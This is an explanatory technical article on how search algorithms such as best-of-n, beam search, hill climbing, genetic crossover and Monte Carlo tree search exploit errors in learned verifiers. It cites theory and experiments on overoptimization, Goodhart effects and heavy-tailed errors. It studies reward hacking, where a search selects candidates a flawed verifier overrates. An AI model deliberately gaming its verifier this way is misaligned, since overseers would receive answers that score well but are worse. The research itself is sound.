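# How the choice of search algorithm changes the exploitation of learned verifiers at inference time

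## What is a learned verifier, and how do programs search against one?

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that scores candidate answers, in place of a judgement that would be slow, expensive or unavailable when someone needs the answer. Developers pair it with a second model that writes the candidates, and a search program looks for one with a high score. The search happens at inference time, while the trained models are responding to a request, and does not train either model. Verifiers make mistakes, so the search can find candidates that score well only because of a mistake. How often this happens depends on both the verifier and the search algorithm.

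Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built a simple learned verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems and fine-tuned a language model on most of them. That model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Given enough training data, this improved results about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

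The generator is the model that writes solutions, and the learned verifier is a second model that gives them a verifier score. The true reward is what that score should predict, which here is correctness. In other settings it is human preference or the measured performance of a design. When human labels cost too much, researchers sometimes use a stronger model to provide a "gold" reward instead.

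The verifier in this example had errors from the start. Some training solutions reached the right number by bad reasoning and still counted as correct. A verifier much smaller than its generator also worked surprisingly well, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that it may rely on fairly coarse heuristics. As they increased the number of solutions per problem, accuracy rose until about 400 and then fell. Past that point, extra candidates still never lower the top verifier score, but the true reward goes down. This is called overoptimization, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as characteristic of search against an imperfect reward model. Verifier exploitation (also "reward hacking" or "verifier hacking") means selecting candidates because of the verifier's errors. It can begin long before accuracy falls. At 100 solutions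 per problem, some of the selected solutions are already wrong answers with inflated scores.

### Scoring finished answers and scoring steps

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete response, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step separately. Cobbe and colleagues tried something close to both, with one verifier that made a single prediction at the end of a solution and another that made one after every token (a word or piece of a word). The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, though they used it only to rank finished solutions.

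Some PRMs estimate whether a step is logically valid, while others estimate how likely the solution is to end correctly from that step. These scores can disagree, because a valid step may not help solve the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained the second kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They had the generator finish the solution repeatedly from each step and used the share of correct endings as the training target. They had first tried a PRM based on human step labels, but found it easy to exploit, even with the simplest search. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, and those of their own generator, a PaLM 2 model.

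To rank whole answers with a PRM, a program must also combine the step scores into one number, usually by taking their minimum, product, sum or average, or by using only the last step's score. With the minimum or the product, a single low step score gives the whole answer a low score. With the last step's score, which Snell and colleagues found worked best for their PRM, an earlier bad step counts against the answer only if it lowers the score of the last step.

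### Best-of-n

This is the procedure from the maths example.

1. Draw *n* answers independently from the generator.
2. Score each finished answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The verifier scores only finished answers, and the program selects once, after the generator has written them all, so no score influences what the generator writes. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, consider this a weakness, because the program won't find an answer that the generator almost never produces unless *n* is enormous. The same limit applies to strange, wrong answers that would score well.

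Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Several moderately scored solutions with the same answer can therefore outweigh a single solution with an unusually high score.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing makes small changes to one candidate and keeps those that raise the score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. With a deterministic sampler, the same noise always yields the same picture, so a program can look for better pictures by searching over the noise.

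1. Draw one random noise pattern, the pivot.
2. Make *N* variants of it, each a small fixed distance away.
3. Turn each variant into a picture and score it.
4. Make the best variant the new pivot, and go back to step 2.

Strict hill climbing would also check that the new pivot scores higher than the old one, but the steps that Ma and colleagues list do not include that check. With or without it, the verifier scores edited versions of a complete candidate. The program selects once per round, so it makes 50 selections in 50 rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

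In text, the nearest equivalent of a small change is a revision. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports an essay-writing experiment in which repeated refinement raised the evaluator's scores while human annotators' scores fell. However, a chain of revisions is not necessarily hill climbing. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to revise its own maths answers and found that it turned around 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones, so they used a verifier or a majority vote to pick an answer from the whole chain afterwards. When the verifier picks, the selection rule is the same as in best-of-n, but the candidates are no longer independent.

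### Crossover-based search

Crossover makes a new candidate from parts of two or more existing ones. It is the characteristic operation of genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and breed from the better ones.

1. Generate a population of complete answers and score them.
2. Draw parents at random, favouring those with high scores.
3. Combine the parents into a child, and usually alter the child a little (mutation).
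4. Score the children and add them to the population.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of generations, then return the highest-scoring candidate.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write new plans from earlier ones. Its program, Mind Evolution, gives the model up to five parent plans with feedback on each and prompts it to write an improved plan. By default, the program runs four partly separate populations for ten generations and produces at most 800 answers. Those answers come from at most 200 conversations with the model, most of which begin with a random draw of parents weighted by score, so a weak plan still has some chance of becoming a parent. Best-of-800 would score as many answers but select only once.

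Xu and colleagues use crossover more literally, joining the opening steps of one line of reasoning to the later steps of another. The verifier then scores the combined answer, which may be one the generator would rarely write from start to finish.

Most of this work on language models does not use a learned verifier in the ordinary sense. Lee and colleagues scored plans with hand-written checking programs and left noisy, learned evaluators to future work. In Xu and colleagues' maths and programming tests, the language model wrote the verifier for each problem. For image generators, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) applies genetic algorithms to the noise and treats the reward function as a black box, so the method can use a learned verifier without changes.

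### Beam search

Tree search builds an answer step by step and scores partial answers to decide which to extend. Beam search is the simpler form. Snell and colleagues run it with *N* candidates and a branching number *M*.

1. Sample *N* versions of the first step.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the best *N*/*M* and discard the rest.
4. Sample *M* continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to *N*.
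5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds, and choose among the finished answers by verifier score.

With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, the search keeps four of sixteen partial answers each round. A ten-step solution goes through about ten of these cuts, plus the final choice. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses similar settings. It keeps four partial answers and generates 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so each cut selects four from 16, 32 or 48. The search never returns to a discarded partial answer, even if its low score was a mistake.

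Some programs extend candidates beyond the current step before choosing which to keep. In lookahead search, Snell and colleagues extend each candidate by up to *k* more steps and use the score at the end of that extension, which they count as *N* × (*k* + 1) samples instead of *N*. *GPRM* (2026) also selects one step at a time, but it extends each candidate to a full solution first. At each step, the generator writes eight complete solutions that share the steps so far, the verifier scores the current step together with everything that follows it, and the program commits to a step that the verifier marks correct.

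### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) records how well each branch has done and can return to a branch that looked poor at first. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the version commonly used with language models.

1. Selection: start from the question and walk down the tree of partial answers, taking the most promising child each time, until the walk reaches a leaf.
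2. Expansion: generate several next steps from that leaf.
3. Simulation: keep extending, following the highest-scoring step each time, until the answer is complete.
4. Backpropagation: add the completed answer's cumulative score to the record of every partial answer along the path, and add one to each visit count.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of passes ("rollouts"), then return the completed answer with the highest cumulative score.

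"Most promising" in the selection phase has a formula. From a partial answer *s*, the program takes the next step *a* with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average score of the completed answers that went through that step, *P* is the probability that the generator assigns to the step, the *N*s count visits, and *c* is a constant. The right-hand term is a bonus for rarely visited steps, and it shrinks as a step gets more visits. The verifier affects *Q*, every choice in the simulation phase, and the final pick.

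*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 to 128 rollouts and depths of 8 to 20 steps as typical for maths problems. At one choice per level per rollout, the search makes between 128 and 2,560 choices per problem, and the verifier at least partly steers nearly all of them. Snell and colleagues did not run full MCTS. They argued that its exploratory randomness mainly helps to learn a value function, and that lookahead search therefore represents MCTS fairly when the verifier is fixed.

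The number of selections is only a crude measure of optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search has selected for the verifier score. Ten successive choices between two candidates keep one in 1,024, which is about as strict as a single choice among a thousand. But in every procedure here except best-of-n, the score also determines what the next candidates are built from, so a scoring error in an early selection can affect all later candidates. In best-of-n, an error can only promote an answer that the generator wrote without any influence from the score.

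### Surrogate models in engineering

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier, and attempts to speed up optimization with fast approximate models date back to the 1960s, according to Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*. An evolutionary algorithm needs many evaluations, and a single three-dimensional airflow simulation takes over ten hours on a high-performance computer, according to Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*. So engineers simulate a limited number of designs, fit a model such as a polynomial or a neural network to the results, and let the evolutionary algorithm search against the fitted model.

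The fitted model is called a surrogate model, and one run of the experiment or full simulation it approximates is called a true evaluation. "True" is relative, because the simulation is itself a substitute for a wind tunnel.

A false optimum is an optimum of the surrogate that is not an optimum of the true function. For example, a fitted curve can pass through every measured design and still have its best value in a gap between two of them, where the real performance is poor. Jin considers an evolutionary algorithm very likely to converge to a false optimum if it relies on the surrogate alone, because the measured designs are few and badly spread over a space with many dimensions. The concept fits hill climbing and genetic search better than best-of-n, which does not move step by step towards an optimum, though the sample it selects still tends to have an inflated score. A surrogate's errors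 can also help, because a model that smooths over small bumps in the true function can keep a search from getting stuck on one of them.

The two fields mostly have different words for the same things.

| Language and image models | Engineering optimization |
|---|---|
| Learned verifier, reward model | Surrogate model, meta-model |
| Verifier score | Predicted fitness |
| True reward | Original fitness function |
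| A human or gold-model label, or a check against the known answer | True evaluation |
| Candidate answer | Design, individual |
| Verifier exploitation | Convergence to a false optimum |

The engineering results carry over only partly to language models, because engineers can usually obtain some true evaluations during the search and use them to correct the surrogate. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Evolutionary Optimization*, call this the on-line case. In the off-line case the search gets no new data; their examples include a blast furnace for which only noisy production records exist. They note that researchers have proposed few algorithms for off-line problems, and that solutions are hard to validate before they are implemented. A deployed language model is usually in the off-line case, because nobody has the correct answer to a user's question to check against. Programming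 tasks with unit tests are an exception, because the search can run the tests.

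## Why does the highest-scoring candidate tend to disappoint?

A verifier's score is partly true quality and partly error. Picking the highest score therefore favours candidates that the verifier overrates as well as candidates that are good, and the winner is usually both to some degree. Even when the errors average zero over all candidates, they average more than zero among the winners.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this bias in business decisions, where an executive chooses the option that analysts estimate to be most valuable. In its simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the executive is disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's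 Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the disappointments in the original paper much too small (0.22 and 0.05).

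Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and move it towards what was expected beforehand. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the prior expectations are the same, this lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so the executive picks the same option but is less surprised by the result. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have unreliable labels ranging from 36 to 60, but each holds 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is a worse choice than the box marked 50.

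### A worked example

Suppose that true quality *V* and verifier error *X* are independent standard normal variables across a generator's candidates, and that the score is their sum, *S* = *V* + *X*. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of *n* independent standard normal draws averages 1.54 for *n* = 10, 2.51 for *n* = 100 and 3.24 for *n* = 1,000, so the highest-scoring candidate's expected score is √2 times these values. Because quality and error have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of any given score.

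| *n* | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Disappointment | True quality with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the highest-scoring candidate's score and its true quality roughly doubles as the number of candidates, *n*, grows from 10 to 1,000, but its true quality never falls. At every *n*, its true quality is 71% of what a perfect verifier would achieve.

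Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables. With both averages set to zero, it is

$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors had three times the variance of true quality, only a quarter of the winner's score would reflect true quality, but a higher score would still mean higher expected quality. However, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments and concluded that this kind of error could not be the whole explanation.

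A verifier's score can be only weakly correlated with true quality among the top candidates and still be useful for choosing between them. In the worked example, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates and only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because true quality keeps rising. They extended the result to normal errors that are correlated with quality, provided that quality varies more than error does. When quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality is always a linear function of the score, so it can't rise and then fall, and overoptimization must have another cause.

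### Errors with heavy tails

One possibility is that huge errors are much more common than a normal distribution would allow. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in that case. Their theorem has these conditions:

- *V* and *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors passes a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does. In other words, when the sum is huge, it is nearly always because one of the two errors is huge.
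- *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*: for some *p* > 1, the ratio *t*<sup>*p*</sup> · P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V]$$

When a verifier's errors have heavy tails, candidates with extreme enough scores are, on average, no better than candidates picked at random. Suppose a candidate scores 100. The score could come from an error of 100 and ordinary quality, or from an error of 98 and excellent quality. With heavy tails, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 98, so the score carries almost no information about quality. With a normal distribution, the larger error would be far rarer, so excellent quality would be the more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality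 of high scorers grows without limit as their scores rise.

These theorems concern candidates above a score threshold. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits for best-of-n itself, assuming that errors are independent and true reward has a maximum. As *n* grows, true reward climbs towards that maximum if the errors are normal. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of a random pick, so if some moderate *n* does better than random, true reward peaks and then declines. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink by a constant factor per unit, it levels off. For instance, if one answer in ten is correct, a correct answer adds 1 to the score and the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, then accuracy levels off at about 23%.

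In the simulations, performance clearly declined within 512 candidates when errors had the heaviest tails. With one milder distribution, it was still improving at 512, although the theory guarantees an eventual return to the average there too. Performance that has only improved so far may therefore still decline as candidates are added.

Capping or squashing the scores doesn't help best-of-n, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the same candidate ranked first. Capping or squashing can help in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward also matters, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophic case.

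Training is also more exposed than best-of-n to heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues showed that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by producing a few answers with enormous rewards slightly more often. Best-of-n can pick such an answer only if it is among the *n* samples drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward best-of-n can reach grows at most on the order of a power of log *n*.

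To test whether real verifiers have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models and ran an optimizer that searched for high-reward sequences. On text from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal, and the optimizer found only small gains. One reward model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Scores are only indirect evidence about errors, but these results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for most of the declines that researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality explains them instead.

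### Errors that depend on quality

A verifier's errors can ruin the search even if they have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. If bad answers get more erratic scores than good ones, the highest scores will go to bad answers once the search considers enough candidates.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. The top score in each group grows roughly as its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log *n*). If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the correct ones win at small *n* and lose at large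 *n*. The two top scores draw level at about

$$n^\star = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

Here *r* is how much higher correct answers score on average, divided by how much larger the standard deviation of wrong answers is. *n*\* only roughly indicates where accuracy peaks, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, *n*\* is about 260 if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, but only about 7 if they have 1.5. Past *n*\*, accuracy falls towards zero, which is worse than picking at random.

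Gui and colleagues proved a similar result for graded quality. If the errors are normally distributed and their variance peaks at one particular level of true reward, the winner's true reward approaches that level as *n* grows. When that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than random selection. In one simulated failure, the verifier's ranking accuracy was still 83%. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem because they average over all candidates, while best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/*n* of scores. At *n* = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues found few such failures in real candidate pools, and all were in code generation.

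The selected candidate can be far worse than a random one. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They construct a case where the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, yet expected quality goes to minus infinity as selection tightens, because the errors have their thickest tails among the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which quality falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So when error and quality are linked, the shape of the error's tail is not enough to predict the outcome.

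Sometimes the link between error and quality only limits the gain. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, candidates between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates get exact scores. Extreme scores come almost entirely from the middle group, so the winner's quality can't grow without limit as it would if errors were independent of quality. The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a better candidate within the middle group still needs a smaller error to reach a given score.

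### Leaving the verifier's training data

In the cases so far, the candidates all come from one fixed distribution, and more search only reaches further into its upper end. A search can also produce candidates unlike any in the verifier's training data. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the first problem, the ordinary selection of noise, "regressional" and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. They call the second "extremal", which occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal breaks down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour can be sharp.

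Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart effects into two cases. In one, the model was too simple all along, like a low-degree polynomial that fits well where the data are and badly elsewhere. Surrogate models in engineering get false optima this way. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind gets too strong for a gauge and its readings are too low. More data from the familiar region may improve the polynomial but will not reveal a change that occurs only outside that region.

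Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and a search will then find answers that are far too long. They expected this kind of error to be the main cause of the falls in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues attributed the same falls to dependence between error and quality. Neither group tested its explanation separately, and both could be right, since a reward model that overrates very long answers makes its largest errors on answers that are bad because of their length.

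For best-of-n, the two problems are hard to separate. The generator wrote every candidate without guidance from the verifier, so the winner among 1,000 is unusual but still drawn from the generator's normal output. If the verifier was trained on the same generator's output, its training data may include a few similar answers, though probably not many. If it was trained on another model's output, as the first PRM of Snell and colleagues was, the candidates may differ from its training data even before any search begins.

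The amount of training data also limits how much search can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of preference comparisons used to train the verifier and *K* is the KL divergence that the optimization may spend. For best-of-n, *K* is a little below log *n*. Their argument is that optimization can gain only from responses about which the comparisons carry some information, and the best of those can only be so good. The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, which leaves no room for a verifier to generalize from one answer to a similar one. Still, the formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It puts a ceiling on the gain. It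 does not by itself explain a decline.

### Random and fixed errors

Verifier error can be random or fixed, and the difference hardly matters for a single selection but matters a great deal for repeated ones. Random error changes each time the verifier scores the same candidate. A language model that samples a written critique before giving a grade has error of this kind. Fixed error depends on the candidate and is the same at every scoring. A typical reward model always gives the same text the same score, so its error is fixed, even though it looks like noise across different candidates.

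In the worked example with *n* = 10, the winner has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. If the error is random, scoring the winner again gives 1.09 on average. If the error is fixed, scoring it again gives the same score, so agreement between repeated scores doesn't show that the score is right.

Repeated scoring helps only against random error. Averaging four scorings per candidate reduces a random error variance of 1 to 0.25. At *n* = 100, the winner's true quality then rises from 1.77 to 2.24, and the disappointment drops from 1.77 to 0.56. If the error is fixed, the program does four times as many scorings and picks the same winner.

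A search that runs over many rounds can repeatedly exploit a fixed error. If some phrase leads the verifier to overrate an answer, a slightly edited version that keeps the phrase will probably be overrated too, and later edits can add more of whatever raised the score. The search can't exploit random error this way as long as the program rescores the surviving candidates each round. If the program instead stores the best score so far and never rechecks it, one lucky score can block better candidates for the rest of the run, much as a fixed error would.

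### What this predicts for different algorithms

How much a search algorithm exploits the verifier should depend first on how often it selects. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one selection among *n* candidates inflates the score by about σ√(2 log *n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. A tree search incurs this inflation at every step, but frequent selection also improves true quality. Suppose each answer in the worked example has three parts, which independently contribute a third each of the variance in both quality and error. Best-of-10 on whole answers gives a true quality of 1.09. Choosing the best of ten versions of each part takes the same amount of generated text and gives a true quality of 1.88, with a score that is also 1.88 too high. This example favours step-by-step search because it assumes that the verifier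 scores each part as reliably as it scores the whole answer, and that an early choice never spoils a later part.

A candidate's distance from the training data should matter as well. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the original model, whereas in reinforcement learning each update starts from the result of the last one. Hill climbing and crossover also build on earlier results. Manheim and Garrabrant note that evolutionary selection differs from a simple threshold because each new generation comes from candidates selected in the previous one. Such searches can gradually reach candidates that the generator would almost never write unaided. Tree search is probably in between, since the generator still writes every step but continues from openings selected using the verifier's scores.

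Search algorithms also differ in whether the verifier's errors persist from one selection to the next. Best-of-n selects only once, so an overrated candidate can be chosen but cannot affect later candidates. In hill climbing, each edited candidate is likely to keep whatever the verifier overrated in the current one. A crossover child takes only some of its material from each parent, so it may drop an overrated passage or combine two of them. In beam search, an overrated opening stays in every continuation, although a low score at a later step may expose the problem. Monte Carlo tree search averages scores across completions, which reduces errors specific to one completion but not errors that come from the opening they share.

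## How does the true reward change as best-of-n draws more samples?

Measuring this takes the true reward of thousands of selected answers, so researchers usually let a gold model stand in for human judges.

1. The generator writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers train a weaker model, the verifier, on those choices.
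3. A search selects answers to new prompts by verifier score.
4. The gold model grades the selected answers.

Gold scores are easy to obtain, so researchers can grade a large pool of answers to each prompt and use it to calculate the expected result for every smaller *n*. But only disagreements with the gold model count as errors, and the gold model also makes errors. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

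### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

The number of samples has no direct equivalent in other algorithms, so researchers often convert it into a KL divergence. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the search returns it divided by the probability that the generator writes it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the search returns. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimization has taken place, and gives a simple case in which a program samples until an answer meets some condition. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of that condition's probability. Sampling until an answer falls in the verifier's top 1% therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.61 nats.

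The calculation for best-of-n is only slightly longer. Let *u* be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other *n* − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and any of the *n* samples could be the winner. So the search is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as the generator to return it, a result that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves for continuous scores. Averaging the logarithm gives

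$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the base policy is 1.40 nats at *n* = 10, 3.62 at 100 and 5.91 at 1,000. At *n* = 100 it is about one nat lower than it would be from sampling until an answer falls in the top 1%, because the best of 100 samples misses the top 1% in 37% of cases.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that two samples never tie. It is only an upper bound for a language model, which can write the same answer twice. Many papers had used it as an equality before *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave a counterexample. It uses a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the search draws, while the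 formula grows without limit. The paper also proves that the formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely answer. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, but can be far off when the answer is a single word or number. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same upper bound on KL divergence, along with bounds for several other divergences.

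The formula doesn't depend on the verifier, so KL divergence measures how strictly best-of-n selects, regardless of what it selects for. A verifier that gave every text a fixed random score would move best-of-n as far from the generator as a perfect verifier would, without improving the answers.

To get the true reward, one also needs to know how good the answers are at each position in the verifier's ranking. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true reward at position *u*, Gui and colleagues write the true reward of best-of-n as

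$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

They proved that *V* can't have more peaks and troughs than *Q*. If true reward falls as *n* grows, there must be a stretch of the ranking where answers with higher scores are worse. This happens, for example, when a verifier overrates a rare kind of wrong answer. The position of that stretch determines how large *n* must be before the fall appears. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result at *n* = 10 by at most 1% of the range of possible rewards, and it has its full effect only when *n* is in the thousands.

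### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues ran the gold-model experiment with models from the GPT-3 family, which are small and old by current standards. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the generator usually 1.2 billion, and the verifiers between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers set a tenth aside for validation. They optimized against each verifier with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts the generator's weights so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

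Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average gold score of the original generator to zero. Then the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α determines the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, both change with the size of the verifier. For RL, a single value of α fit verifiers of every size, and only β changed. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

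The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) As the number of samples grows, the score rises quickly and then falls slowly. If α/β is 4, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 samples. It takes about 314,000 samples to lose half of the peak gain and 24 million to lose all of it. The position of the peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If α/β is 5 instead of 4, the peak moves from 150 samples to about 1,400. The maths verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021, whose accuracy peaked at about 400 samples, falls between the two, at 5 nats.

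Larger verifiers had a smaller β, so the gold score began to decline later. More training data also helped, but verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues tried only two generator sizes, and the difference mattered little. The larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its verifier and gold scores were almost the same as for the smaller one.

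RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and far more before the gold score began to fall, so it looks slower and safer when the gold score is plotted against KL. But at the same verifier score, the two methods had similar gold scores, although RL's was somewhat lower at first and later reached a somewhat higher peak.

The likely reason is that RL makes many changes that affect neither the verifier's score nor the gold model's, such as drift in wording, and these still add to the KL divergence. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

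### The effect of more training labels

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. The √min{log *M*, *K*} rule that Aouad and colleagues published in September 2026 fills that gap. In full, the gain in true reward from *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits any search, even with a perfect verifier. If true reward is normally distributed, a search that moves *K* nats from the generator can't raise its average by more than σ√(2*K*). For *n* = 100 and σ = 1 that is 2.69, and the best of 100 normal draws does average 2.51. The second term is the limit set by the labels, since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M*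 answers and only a fraction *p* of them are relevant.

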